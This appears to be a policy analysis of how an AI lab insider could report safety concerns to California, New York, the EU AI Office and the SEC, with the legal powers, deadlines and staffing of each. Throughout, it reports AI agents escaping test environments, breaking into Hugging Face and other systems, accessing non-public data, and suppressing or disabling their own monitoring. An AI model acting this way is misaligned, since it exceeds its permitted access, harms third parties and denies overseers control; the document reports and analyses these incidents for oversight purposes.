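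OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions, and would keep working constructively with the Attorney General's office. His first point has some merit, since Bonta had said he was examining Anthropic too, and an industry-wide problem may call for general rules more than a suit against one company. But it does not address the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own safeguards.

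These are still allegations. When IBTimes UK reported on the case the day after the filing, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a nuisance. Bonta wrote about the suit again on 22 November, and Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* mentioned no ruling then.

### Where the evidence came from

Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI itself. It announced its agents' role in the intrusion in July and published a technical report in August. In October it disclosed that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, which Bonta cites in the suit, according to the Associated Press. The company also reported the figure of more than 80 losses of control. Bonta has described the Hugging Face attack as one of "80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK points out that these are cases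 reported by the company, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

People outside OpenAI supplied much of the remaining information. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Outsiders have since helped identify similar incidents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation in August 2026 and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

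Insiders are much less visible in the state investigations. In the complaint, the California Department of Justice quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Their warning is about the pace of AI progress in general and contains no facts about the July attack. Such warnings have had some political effect. In September, Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general cited insiders' warnings, along with the recent incidents, when they urged Congress to regulate large AI developers.

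An insider may still have helped the state privately, since covered employees' reports are exempt from public records requests. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. An employee could have told the state this, but the state could equally have inferred it from OpenAI's published reports.

An earlier warning was possible only if somebody at OpenAI knew that something was wrong. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped the testing environment and were misusing other people's resources, which leaves open whether anyone noticed them. If employees saw the signs and managers ignored them, someone could have gone to the Attorney General in June, the month when, the state alleges, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites.

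The second situation may become more common. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or use written instructions to restrain them. If software does the monitoring, fewer employees will see worrying events themselves, and if agents can switch the monitoring off, employees may see nothing that they could report under a whistleblower law.

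Even a prompt report would have left the state little time to act. A report sent on 1 June would have given it 40 days before the attack began. Alabama took 34 days to announce a subpoena after an attack that OpenAI had publicly admitted. At that pace, the state would have requested its first documents about a week before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

The dispute over California's subpoena suggests that an insider could help now by telling officials which incidents to ask about. The state complains that OpenAI gave it only public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knows of. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta's office asked the public for information when it announced the subpoena and again when it sued.

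California sued 47 days after serving the September subpoena, before it had received a full answer. The lawsuit gives it another way to get the records, because a judge can order a party to hand over relevant evidence. A state that already has enough public material for a complaint can do the same. The evaluator's report alone would probably not be enough.

The complaint lists eight state lawyers besides Bonta, more than the three posts his department requested for its work on illegal gambling. The state can evidently find staff for a case it considers a top priority, but it is much less clear that it could run several such cases at once.

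California also has a financial interest in the companies it polices. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that the state had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued OpenAI, but this financial interest might make an official more hesitant to act on a less obvious danger.

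### The 2025 restructuring agreement

California has a source of authority over OpenAI that it lacks over most developers. Bonta was among the officials who cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. He signed a binding agreement with the company that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' summary of the Politico report.

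The agreement contains specific promises that the state can enforce. If OpenAI released a model that the committee had not reviewed, Bonta could argue that the company had broken its agreement with him, without having to show that it had misled customers or created a nuisance. Neither claim in the November suit appears to be for breach of the agreement, but Bonta may still be able to use it to show what OpenAI had promised.

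The agreement would help the state less if the committee reviewed a dangerous model and approved it. As reported, the terms leave the review to OpenAI's own committee and do not give the Attorney General power to block a release. He would have to argue that the review was too poor to count, which is much harder than showing that no review took place.

This could let an insider at OpenAI report a simple fact instead of a complicated technical worry. If the evaluator worked there and reported that the committee had not looked at her model, an official could check her claim before the launch with a single request for the committee's records. She might be less well protected, though, because breaching an agreement with the state does not necessarily violate the law. The agreement would not help her if she worked for another developer.

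### New York's appeal to AI workers

On 17 September, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged workers who knew of dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct in AI development to contact the state (Gurrieri 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Her request covered the whole industry, whereas California had asked for information about OpenAI in connection with a particular investigation.

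Mondaq lists the laws that James could use. New York's SHIELD Act requires companies that hold New Yorkers' personal data, including many based outside the state, to take reasonable steps to protect it. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers hacking and other unauthorised access to computers, and James's office has indicated that it will seek civil remedies under it. She also has broad civil authority to deal with violations of the law.

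These laws fit an incident like the July attack reasonably well. An OpenAI employee who had seen agents entering other organisations' systems could have reported a possible violation of the federal hacking law, and a breach that exposed personal data might have come under the SHIELD Act. These laws fit the evaluator's report poorly, because a model that gives someone dangerous answers about pathogens has not broken into a computer or leaked personal data. New York would have to rely on its general authority, perhaps by arguing that the company had deceived the public about its safeguards.

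That will partly change on 1 January 2027, when New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which James's office helped to draft, takes effect. Large AI developers will have to disclose their safety measures publicly and report safety incidents promptly, and the attorney general will have express authority to sue those that do not comply.

The new powers will help most when an insider can show that a company has hidden something it had to disclose. If the evaluator's company openly admitted that it had no filter, the duty to disclose might give the state little to enforce. Her report would also come too early, because if she wrote to James in late November 2026, her company would release the model in mid-December, about two weeks before the Act took effect.

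## The EU AI Office and its whistleblower tool

The evaluator could also report to the European Commission's AI Office, which opened an online whistleblower tool in late November 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents about general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of task), test the models and take them off the EU market. SB 53 gives no California official the power to take a model off the market. The evaluator works in California, but her employer also has duties in the EU if it sells its models there.

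### Who may use the tool

Anyone with a professional connection to the maker of a general-purpose model may use the tool. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. A contractor who tests models for a lab can therefore report to the AI Office, though SB 53 does not cover such contractors at all. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds suppliers to the list. AIWI supports AI whistleblowers and advised the Commission on the tool's policies, so its praise for the tool deserves somewhat less weight.

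The Commission invites reports of possible breaches of the AI Act and, as AIWI quotes it, of "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". The evaluator could report the missing filter even if she knew of no rule requiring one.

The European Commission explains that each reporter gets a secure inbox, where they can follow the report's progress and answer questions without giving their name. That makes the tool much more useful than an unsigned letter, because officials will almost certainly need to ask the reporter something, such as what a test measured. According to AIWI, three staff members receive all the reports, and they need the reporter's consent before sharing identifying details with a third party. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's promise of "the highest level" of confidentiality,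 backed by certified encryption. AIWI says it cannot verify these protections in practice.

The company might still guess who reported it. If only four people saw the pathogen results and the Office formally demands those results a week later, the company has few people to suspect. The Office could protect the evaluator by asking for every safety test on the model, but it would then lose the advantage of a precise request.

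The Office's two other channels would not suit her. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* describes one for the general public and one for businesses that build products on another company's model, and neither is anonymous. The European Commission says the public channel also excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which set out the duties of general-purpose model makers.

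### Protection from retaliation

For the tool's first eight months, people who reported breaches of the AI Act had to rely mainly on secrecy for protection. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (EUR-Lex, 2019), sets "common minimum standards" for protecting people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, but it did not automatically cover reports about the AI Act until 2 August 2026. Pingen notes that some reports qualified earlier because they also concerned product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security. AIWI argued that the Directive covered the AI Act from the start because the Act is itself a product safety law, but a worker relying on that argument would have needed a good lawyer and taken a risk.

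Since August, a worker who had reasonable grounds to believe her report was true has been protected, even if nobody broke the law. The same protection covers someone who reported anonymously and was later identified. It takes effect through EU member states' national laws, and AIWI believes it covers people whose employment contracts fall under EU law. The evaluator's contract is Californian, so she can use the tool but would get no EU protection if her employer fired her. SB 53 may not protect her either, because the AI Office is not one of the outside authorities it lists.

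### Deadlines and the number of reports

The Office promises to confirm receipt of a report within seven working days and to say within fourteen working days whether it is competent to handle the case. It promises feedback on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances, according to Pingen.

These periods resemble the Directive's, but the Directive's deadlines do not bind the Commission. The Directive instructs member states to pass laws, and its deadlines apply to companies' internal channels and to the national authorities that member states choose to receive reports. AIWI describes the Office's adoption of the Directive's confidentiality standards as voluntary and unprecedented for an EU-level body, and the Office's deadlines appear to be voluntary too. If the Office took eight months to answer the evaluator, it would have broken its own promise without breaching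 the Directive. The Directive does give people who report to EU bodies the same protection from retaliation as people who report to a national authority.

All these deadlines concern what the Office tells the whistleblower. The Office has no deadline for acting against the company, but it could act long before the three months are up.

The tool has been open for a year, but the Commission does not appear to have published a count of the reports received, and its page about the tool gives no figure. No public information links an insider report to the enforcement steps the Office has taken so far. Because reports are confidential, as they are in California's channel, this lack of information is only weak evidence that the Office has not received or acted on any.

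### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The AI Act sets out the powers roughly in the order in which officials would use them.

| Power | What must come first | Does it reach an unreleased model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific panel's alert (Article 90) | The panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level | Unclear, and an alert compels nothing by itself |
| Request for information (Article 91) | A stated legal basis and purpose | Disputed, though the company's other models may provide a way in |
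| Evaluation (Article 92) | Consultation of the AI Board, and either inadequate information or a systemic risk to investigate | Disputed |
| Safety mitigations (Article 93) | An evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern | Disputed |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | A finding that the step is necessary and appropriate | Restriction is disputed, and withdrawal and recall presuppose a release |
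| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach | Only if the duty behind it does |

The scientific panel is a group of independent experts, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Besides sending alerts, it can ask the Commission to demand information that the panel needs for its work. The whistleblower tool sends reports to the Office, so the evaluator's report would lead to an alert only if the Office passed her concern to the panel or she contacted its members herself.

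*Article 91* lets the Commission request information from a provider without evidence of wrongdoing. It can ask for the documents that the provider must keep under the Act, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first but does not have to. The request must include a deadline, but the article sets no minimum, so an official who took the evaluator seriously could in principle demand her test results within two days.

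AP reported that the Commission also reserves the right to interview AI company staff during investigations. According to Mondaq, the power to interview people and inspect premises comes from Article 75a, which covers AI systems under the Office's exclusive supervision, such as a chatbot whose maker also built the underlying model. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interviews, so in an investigation of the model itself, the evaluator's manager might never have to answer an official's questions in person. This makes the evaluator's own account more valuable.

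The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Office to evaluate a model by testing it directly if the company's answers are not enough to judge whether it complies. The Office may also evaluate the most capable models, those "with systemic risk", to investigate dangers at EU level, without first requesting information. An alert from the panel is a particular reason for such an evaluation but is not required. Before either kind of evaluation, the Office must consult the AI Board, which brings together the member states. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

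*Article 93* of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation and copyright, but that clause omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties for models with systemic risk. To ask for safety mitigations, the Commission needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model does not mention an evaluation. Read literally, the article lets the Commission pull a model from the market without evaluating it, but requires an evaluation before the Commission can use the mitigation clause to ask for the evaluator's missing filter. A court would probably expect strong evidence before a model is pulled, so in practice an evaluation may be necessary for both.

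Article 93 also offers a quicker way to settle a case. If a company with a systemic-risk model offers to put mitigations in place during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case. A company that wants a smooth European launch might well promise to finish a filter before launching.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. According to Mondaq, a company can also be fined for ignoring a request, answering it misleadingly or obstructing an evaluation. The prospect of such a large fine could persuade a company to spend three more weeks working on a filter.

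### Models that are not yet on the market

The most important legal uncertainty is whether any of this applies to the evaluator's model before release. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission's view that safety duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". If that is right, the evaluator's company already has a duty to reduce the pathogen risk.

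Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier described the Act's reach more narrowly in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* He said the Act applies from the testing phase if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market, and his examples included cyberattacks and biological misuse. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July could meet that test if the effects reached the EU, but the evaluator's model probably would not, because it has not escaped.

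Four members of the European Parliament say the rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". They have a good argument, because the Act excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market. One of the four, Brando Benifei, led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act. He told Soares that the Office can restrict or recall dangerous models "placed on the EU market", so his complaint is about what happens before then. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around concepts such as placing something on the market, and that experts have no clear consensus on models still in testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also focuses on this question in its account of this summer's incidents.

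Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, an unofficial copy of the Act, defines "making available on the market" as supplying a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission cannot sensibly withdraw or recall a model that nobody outside the company has. It could argue that it may "restrict" a supply that is about to begin, but the company would answer that there is nothing yet to restrict.

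The Office probably has a stronger legal basis for demanding information. If the evaluator's company already sells older models in Europe, the Office can ask how it manages systemic risk in those models, and a truthful answer about its procedures may well reveal something about the new one. A model that the company only uses internally is the hardest case, because there is no launch to restrict and the company can argue that the model never enters the market.

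The Commission has treated one testing accident as reportable. In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not file the report the Act required. An insider could have pointed out the missing report, but in May the Office could not yet impose fines, and the Directive did not yet automatically protect people who reported breaches of the Act.

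### How many people work on this

Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, cites a Commission official who said the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, also writing in July, put the unit that evaluates advanced models at 36. That unit is probably the AI safety team, counted on a slightly different date. The October article in The New Indian Express puts the whole Office at about 125 staff, which could reflect departures or a narrower count.

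Most of these people do not supervise frontier models. Dagens PS, a Swedish business news site, cites researcher Théophile Touzet's estimate that about 35 do, and reports that the work will probably need more than 150, which is more than the Office's entire staff. Soares quotes Chloé Touzet, policy lead at the organisation SaferAI, saying that about 35 people work on enforcement. The two articles may well be citing the same person under different first names, so they are not clearly independent. The figure of 150 has no published working and is best treated as an informed opinion.

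Soares reports that the Commission had only proposed 38 new posts for the Office, and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. AP reported that the EU was expanding the Office by 38 people, which made the shortage sound closer to being solved than it was. The proposed posts are separate from the 38 people already in the AI safety team. If all the new recruits joined the evaluation unit, it would have 74 people, about half of what the estimate calls for. According to Dagens PS, hiring is slow largely because the EU's rigid pay scales cannot match salaries in the AI industry.

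The Office is still far better equipped than California to understand the evaluator's report. It has a team dedicated to AI safety and recently appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. But the same team has to monitor every major developer, and a thorough evaluation of one model could occupy much of the team for weeks.

### What the Office has done since August

At the end of July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed them about their models' intrusions before disclosing them publicly. The officials would see whether they needed "to follow up more formally", according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Office's enforcement powers took effect two days later.

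Accounts differ on when the Office first used its new powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, which made him well placed to know, and because 29 August was a Saturday. If it is correct, the Office took 22 days to use its new powers and sent its requests on the day Alabama announced its subpoena.

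Some of the requests concerned security, independent testing and the monitoring of models in use. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The Office titled the requests "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company need not answer a "simple" request about an AI system, but under Article 91 the provider of a general-purpose model "shall supply" what the Commission asks for. Dpa also describes the requests as binding.

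The Commission first named recipients in October, when its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed to dpa that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' article, the Office had first looked at documents that the two American companies supplied voluntarily and found them insufficient.

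In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. According to Uuk's newsletter, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

By 24 November, three months after the first requests, the Office's only known enforcement was asking for information. The EU had also tested Anthropic's Mythos model, but getting access took months after US export control orders, according to The New Indian Express. The EU had not announced a restriction on any frontier model or a fine for its maker.

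### Is the Office moving too slowly?

Chloé Touzet told Soares before enforcement began that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted the Office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models and to use its powers early, rather than wait for a visible disaster in areas such as biological risk. In November, three civil society groups and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote an open letter to EU leaders. Uuk reports that it calls for the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

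The Commission prefers what one official called a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Regnier says the rules are already working because they have forced companies to hand over information, though he declined to give details. The Commission has a reasonable legal case for going step by step. The Office can evaluate a model to check compliance only after it has found the company's answers inadequate, and a company facing removal from the market will ask a court whether officials tried anything milder. The Office also has only about 36 people to evaluate models, too few to pursue many cases that end up failing.

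That case is weaker for the most dangerous models, because the Act lets the Office evaluate them for systemic risk without waiting for an unsatisfactory answer. The long sequence of questions is therefore partly the Commission's choice. Politics may also slow the Commission down. An EU official admitted to AFP, in a report carried by The New Indian Express, that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on American technology.

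Asking questions for three months is defensible when the subject is an attack that ended in July, because the information will still be useful in December and there is no deadline for a decision. The evaluator, however, needs a decision by a specific day.

### The evaluator's 21 days in Brussels

She would have a stronger legal basis in Brussels than in California if the Commission is right about unreleased models. The Act itself requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission says those risks include biological incidents. A release without adequate protection against pathogen questions could therefore breach the Act even if the company's framework had never mentioned a filter. The company would probably reply that its other safeguards were adequate, and the Office would need technical evidence to show otherwise.

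Suppose she submits her report today, with her test results attached. If the Office took the full 14 working days it allows itself, which is 18 to 20 calendar days, she would learn one to three days before the launch whether it could handle her case. Feedback on what it had done could arrive more than two months after the launch.

The three people who read the reports might see at once that hers was urgent. The Commission could then send a request for information in the first week, with a short deadline, and invite the company to a structured dialogue. Knowing that the Commission was asking about the filter, the company might agree to finish it before the European launch, and the Commission could make that commitment binding. This is her best chance, and it depends on the company being willing to cooperate.

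If the company refused, the Office would have very little time to test the model. It would first have to consult the AI Board, which met on 18 November and expects to meet next in early March, so the consultation would have to happen between meetings. The Office would then need access to an unreleased American model, and the delay over Mythos suggests this could take much longer than two weeks.

The Commission could try to restrict the launch without an evaluation, but the company would have a serious argument that this power does not yet apply. The Commission can clearly restrict or withdraw the model once it goes on sale in Europe on day 21. By then people would be using it, and those outside the EU could keep using it after a restriction or withdrawal. If the company cancelled the launch and kept the model for its own engineers, the Commission's strongest power might never apply.

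## Complaints to the US Securities and Exchange Commission

The SEC has no authority over AI models themselves, but AI insiders have gone to it because it pays for useful reports, accepts them anonymously and can punish companies whose contracts discourage reporting. The evaluator could also report to it if she can show that her company's investors have been misled.

### What the SEC offers an insider

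An insider who wants to report anonymously and still qualify for an award must file through a lawyer, and must identify herself to the SEC before it pays her. Finding a lawyer takes time, but a report drafted by a securities lawyer will probably get through triage more easily than one she writes alone.

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) states that awards range from 10% to 30% of the money the agency collects in a case with sanctions above $1 million. If the evaluator's report led to a $10 million penalty and her company paid it, she would receive between $1 million and $3 million. Because the maximum award is below $5 million, under the SEC's rules she would presumptively receive the full 30% unless she had unreasonably delayed reporting or taken part in the misconduct.

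If her report instead persuaded the company to finish the filter and nobody paid a penalty, she would get nothing. The SEC describes one whistleblower who explained complicated transactions to its staff, helped them write targeted subpoenas and identified witnesses. That person received no payment because the SEC had not collected any money when it issued its final order.

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule covers private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements in which departing employees gave up their right to whistleblower awards.

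Federal law also protects people from retaliation for reporting to the SEC what they reasonably believe is a violation of securities law. SB 53 should protect the evaluator if she reports a catastrophic risk to the SEC, since the agency is a "federal authority" in any ordinary sense.

### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's contracts

The best-known AI complaint to the SEC was about employment contracts. On 1 July 2024 a lawyer wrote to the agency's chair, Gary Gensler, on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The letter referred to a formal complaint the whistleblowers had already filed. The Washington Post obtained the letter from a congressional source, but the complaint remains confidential.

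The whistleblowers' law firm summarised the allegations in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). It alleged that OpenAI's agreements:

- barred employees from disparaging the company, with no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC;
- required the company's consent before employees disclosed confidential information to federal authorities;
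- made employees keep the agreements themselves confidential, even though they contained violations;
- made employees give up the awards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

The letter asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell past and current employees about the violations and their right to report. It also asked the SEC to make OpenAI correct its "culture of secrecy", a request that would be much harder to write into an order than the others.

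OpenAI made the main change to its contracts before the letter. Its spokesperson said it had voided non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees in May 2024 and had since updated its documents, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024). She added that company policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency. NDTV reported that OpenAI also promised a group of senators that it would not enforce non-disparagement agreements, with some exceptions. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator with a long record on whistleblower law, was still worried on 1 August, when he wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the agreements might be stifling reports to regulators.

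Nearly 29 months after the letter, the SEC does not appear to have announced any action on it. The agency may have investigated and closed the matter, or may still be working on it. The delay is discouraging for the evaluator because this complaint suited the agency well. An SEC lawyer could compare a contract with Rule 21F-17 in an afternoon without knowing anything about AI.

The SEC had moved faster in a separate inquiry into whether OpenAI's investors had been misled. The company's board removed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The SEC sent OpenAI a subpoena in December, according to Bloomberg Government's *US SEC Probes Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled, WSJ Says* (2024). But the accusation was public, came from the company's own directors and concerned an executive's honesty, which SEC staff are used to investigating. The inquiry has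 no known public outcome. OODA Loop notes that the SEC often closes investigations without accusing anyone.

### When a safety concern becomes a securities violation

Apart from complaints about contracts, an AI insider's strongest legal basis for a complaint to the SEC is usually a false or misleading statement to investors. The main anti-fraud rule also requires the statement to be material. The Supreme Court defines a material fact as one that a reasonable investor would very likely consider important. For a possible event, courts weigh both how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company.

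The same danger can therefore be a securities violation at one company and not at another, as these hypothetical cases show.

| What the insider knows | What the company has told investors | Is there a likely violation? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A required filter is missing | It applies every safeguard in its framework before release | Yes, if the statement is material |
| A required filter is missing | Nothing about safeguards | Probably not |
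| Nobody monitors some risky tests | It monitors all its tests closely | Possibly |
| Colleagues think AI progress is dangerously fast | Advanced AI could be catastrophic | No |
| Staff need the company's permission to contact the SEC | Nothing about its contracts | Yes, under Rule 21F-17 |

Materiality is an odd measure of catastrophic risk. If a company worth $1.8 trillion releases a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an incident that would destroy half the company's value, the expected loss is $900 million, or 0.05% of that value. A judge might find that too small to matter to an investor, even though the incident could kill many people. The evaluator might do better to stress more likely consequences, such as an expensive recall or a lawsuit by the state.

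OODA Loop points out that these anti-fraud laws bar a company from misleading investors whether it raises money privately or publicly. But a private company makes many of its claims in presentations and documents that only investors see, so a safety evaluator may know that a safeguard is missing without knowing what the company has told investors about it. A listed company has to publish regular reports, which the evaluator can search for claims about safeguards.

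An employee is also better protected if her company is listed. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an employee of a listed company is generally protected if she tells her supervisor about suspected fraud on shareholders, even if she never contacts the SEC. The retaliation protection attached to the SEC's award programme also covers employees of private companies, but the Supreme Court held in 2018 that it applies only to people who have reported to the SEC.

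A listed AI company may tell investors a great deal about danger. In the prospectus it published in October 2026 to sell shares, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Risk factors fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, according to People Matters' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. These include models developing too fast for Anthropic to put adequate safety measures in place, and its safeguards failing to prevent misuse.

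Warnings like these make it harder to argue that a company hid a danger, but they don't protect the company completely. Courts have found that a company can mislead investors by describing a problem as a possibility when it has already happened. If the evaluator's employer warned that its safeguards "may" fall behind its models when executives had already approved a release without a required filter, the SEC could reasonably argue that the warning was misleading. The company would answer that it had disclosed the risk and that nobody had misused the model.

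Vaguer complaints about a company's tone would be much weaker. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot" and mentions existential risk only briefly. He may be right, but the SEC would struggle to prove that a disclosure was false because it gave a risk too little emphasis.

### Insiders and the share offerings

The SEC has unusual leverage when a company prepares to sell shares to the public. The company cannot complete the sale until its registration statement takes effect, and SEC staff can review the draft and ask for changes first. An insider who shows staff that the draft misdescribes the company's safeguards gives them a reason to delay the registration. A delay could worry executives more than a fine, especially if they might miss favorable market conditions.

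*OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (Grinstein, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed confidentially for an IPO on 1 June and that OpenAI had done so by 8 June. Anthropic's public filing came on 26 October, so the SEC could examine its plans for 147 days before the public saw the prospectus. An employee who had worked on the safety passages could have corrected them during that time, but most of her colleagues would not have known what the draft contained. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* reports that Anthropic's shares began trading in November and that OpenAI has put off its offering until 2027. Insiders at OpenAI may therefore still be able to influence what it tells the public.

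No insider's safety complaint to the SEC about either offering appears to have become public, though the agency keeps reports confidential.

Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sued xAI and its parent SpaceX for damages in a California state court three days before SpaceX's planned share offering in June 2026. He alleges that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns and that its neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. A strong SEC complaint based on the same allegations would have needed to identify a statement to SpaceX's investors that his account contradicted.

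SOC Investment Group, an outside group that advises union-affiliated pension funds, wrote to the SEC about SpaceX's offering. It argued that staff turnover around SpaceX's acquisition of xAI should have prompted an analysis of whether xAI's assets had lost value, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. The letter is a useful model for insiders because it connects a staffing problem to the value of what shareholders are buying. The article also notes that the SEC under its current chairman, Paul Atkins, wants to make it easier for companies to go public. Its staff may therefore be reluctant to delay an offering over a disputed safety claim.

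Rule 21F-17 protects insiders less when they take their concerns to someone outside the SEC. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October after reportedly checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that OpenAI says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that the researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Twenty House Democrats have asked OpenAI what the three shared and why sharing it was a firing offence. The rule probably would not cover those chats, whatever they contained, because Greenblatt did not work for the SEC.

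The lawmakers also write, citing The New York Times, that two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. If OpenAI was assuring investors at the time that it monitored such tests carefully, those employees had grounds for an SEC complaint well before July. Without such assurances, the SEC might have had no legal basis to pursue their concern, even though it was a serious safety issue.

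### How the SEC sorts 27,000 tips

The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in the year to September 2025, up 8% from 24,980 the year before. Two people filed about 12,000 of the 2025 tips and more than 14,000 of the 2024 ones. Excluding theirs, tips rose by more than a third, from under 11,000 to about 15,000.

Tips from these two people also distort estimates of the workload. Beri and Baker cite the critic's figure of 30 to 50 staff. At that size, 15,000 tips a year come to between 300 and 500 per person, or one or two every working day, provided staff can set aside the two prolific filers' tips almost at a glance. Ignoring those tips completely would be risky, because someone who has sent thousands of useless tips could still send a good one.

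The total workload may be larger. *SEC announces 2025 enforcement results*, by Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, gives a record total of 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals. This wider count includes reports from outside the award programme. If the same 30 to 50 people had to sort all of them except the 12,000, each would have three to six a day.

Whistleblowers categorise their own tips. In 2025 they labelled 28% as market manipulation, 27% as offering fraud and 11% as corporate disclosures and financials. The evaluator's tip would probably go in the last group, with about 3,000 others. These shares may not reflect what most people report, because two filers submitted 44% of all tips and may favour certain categories.

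According to earlier SEC annual reports, staff in the enforcement division's Office of Market Intelligence read the tips first. They forward a tip about an open investigation to the team working on it, and assign the most promising of the others to a regional office or a specialist unit. Recent cuts may have changed this. Outten & Golden, another law firm with whistleblower clients, reports that the SEC has merged field offices and disbanded some enforcement units to concentrate on traditional harm to investors.

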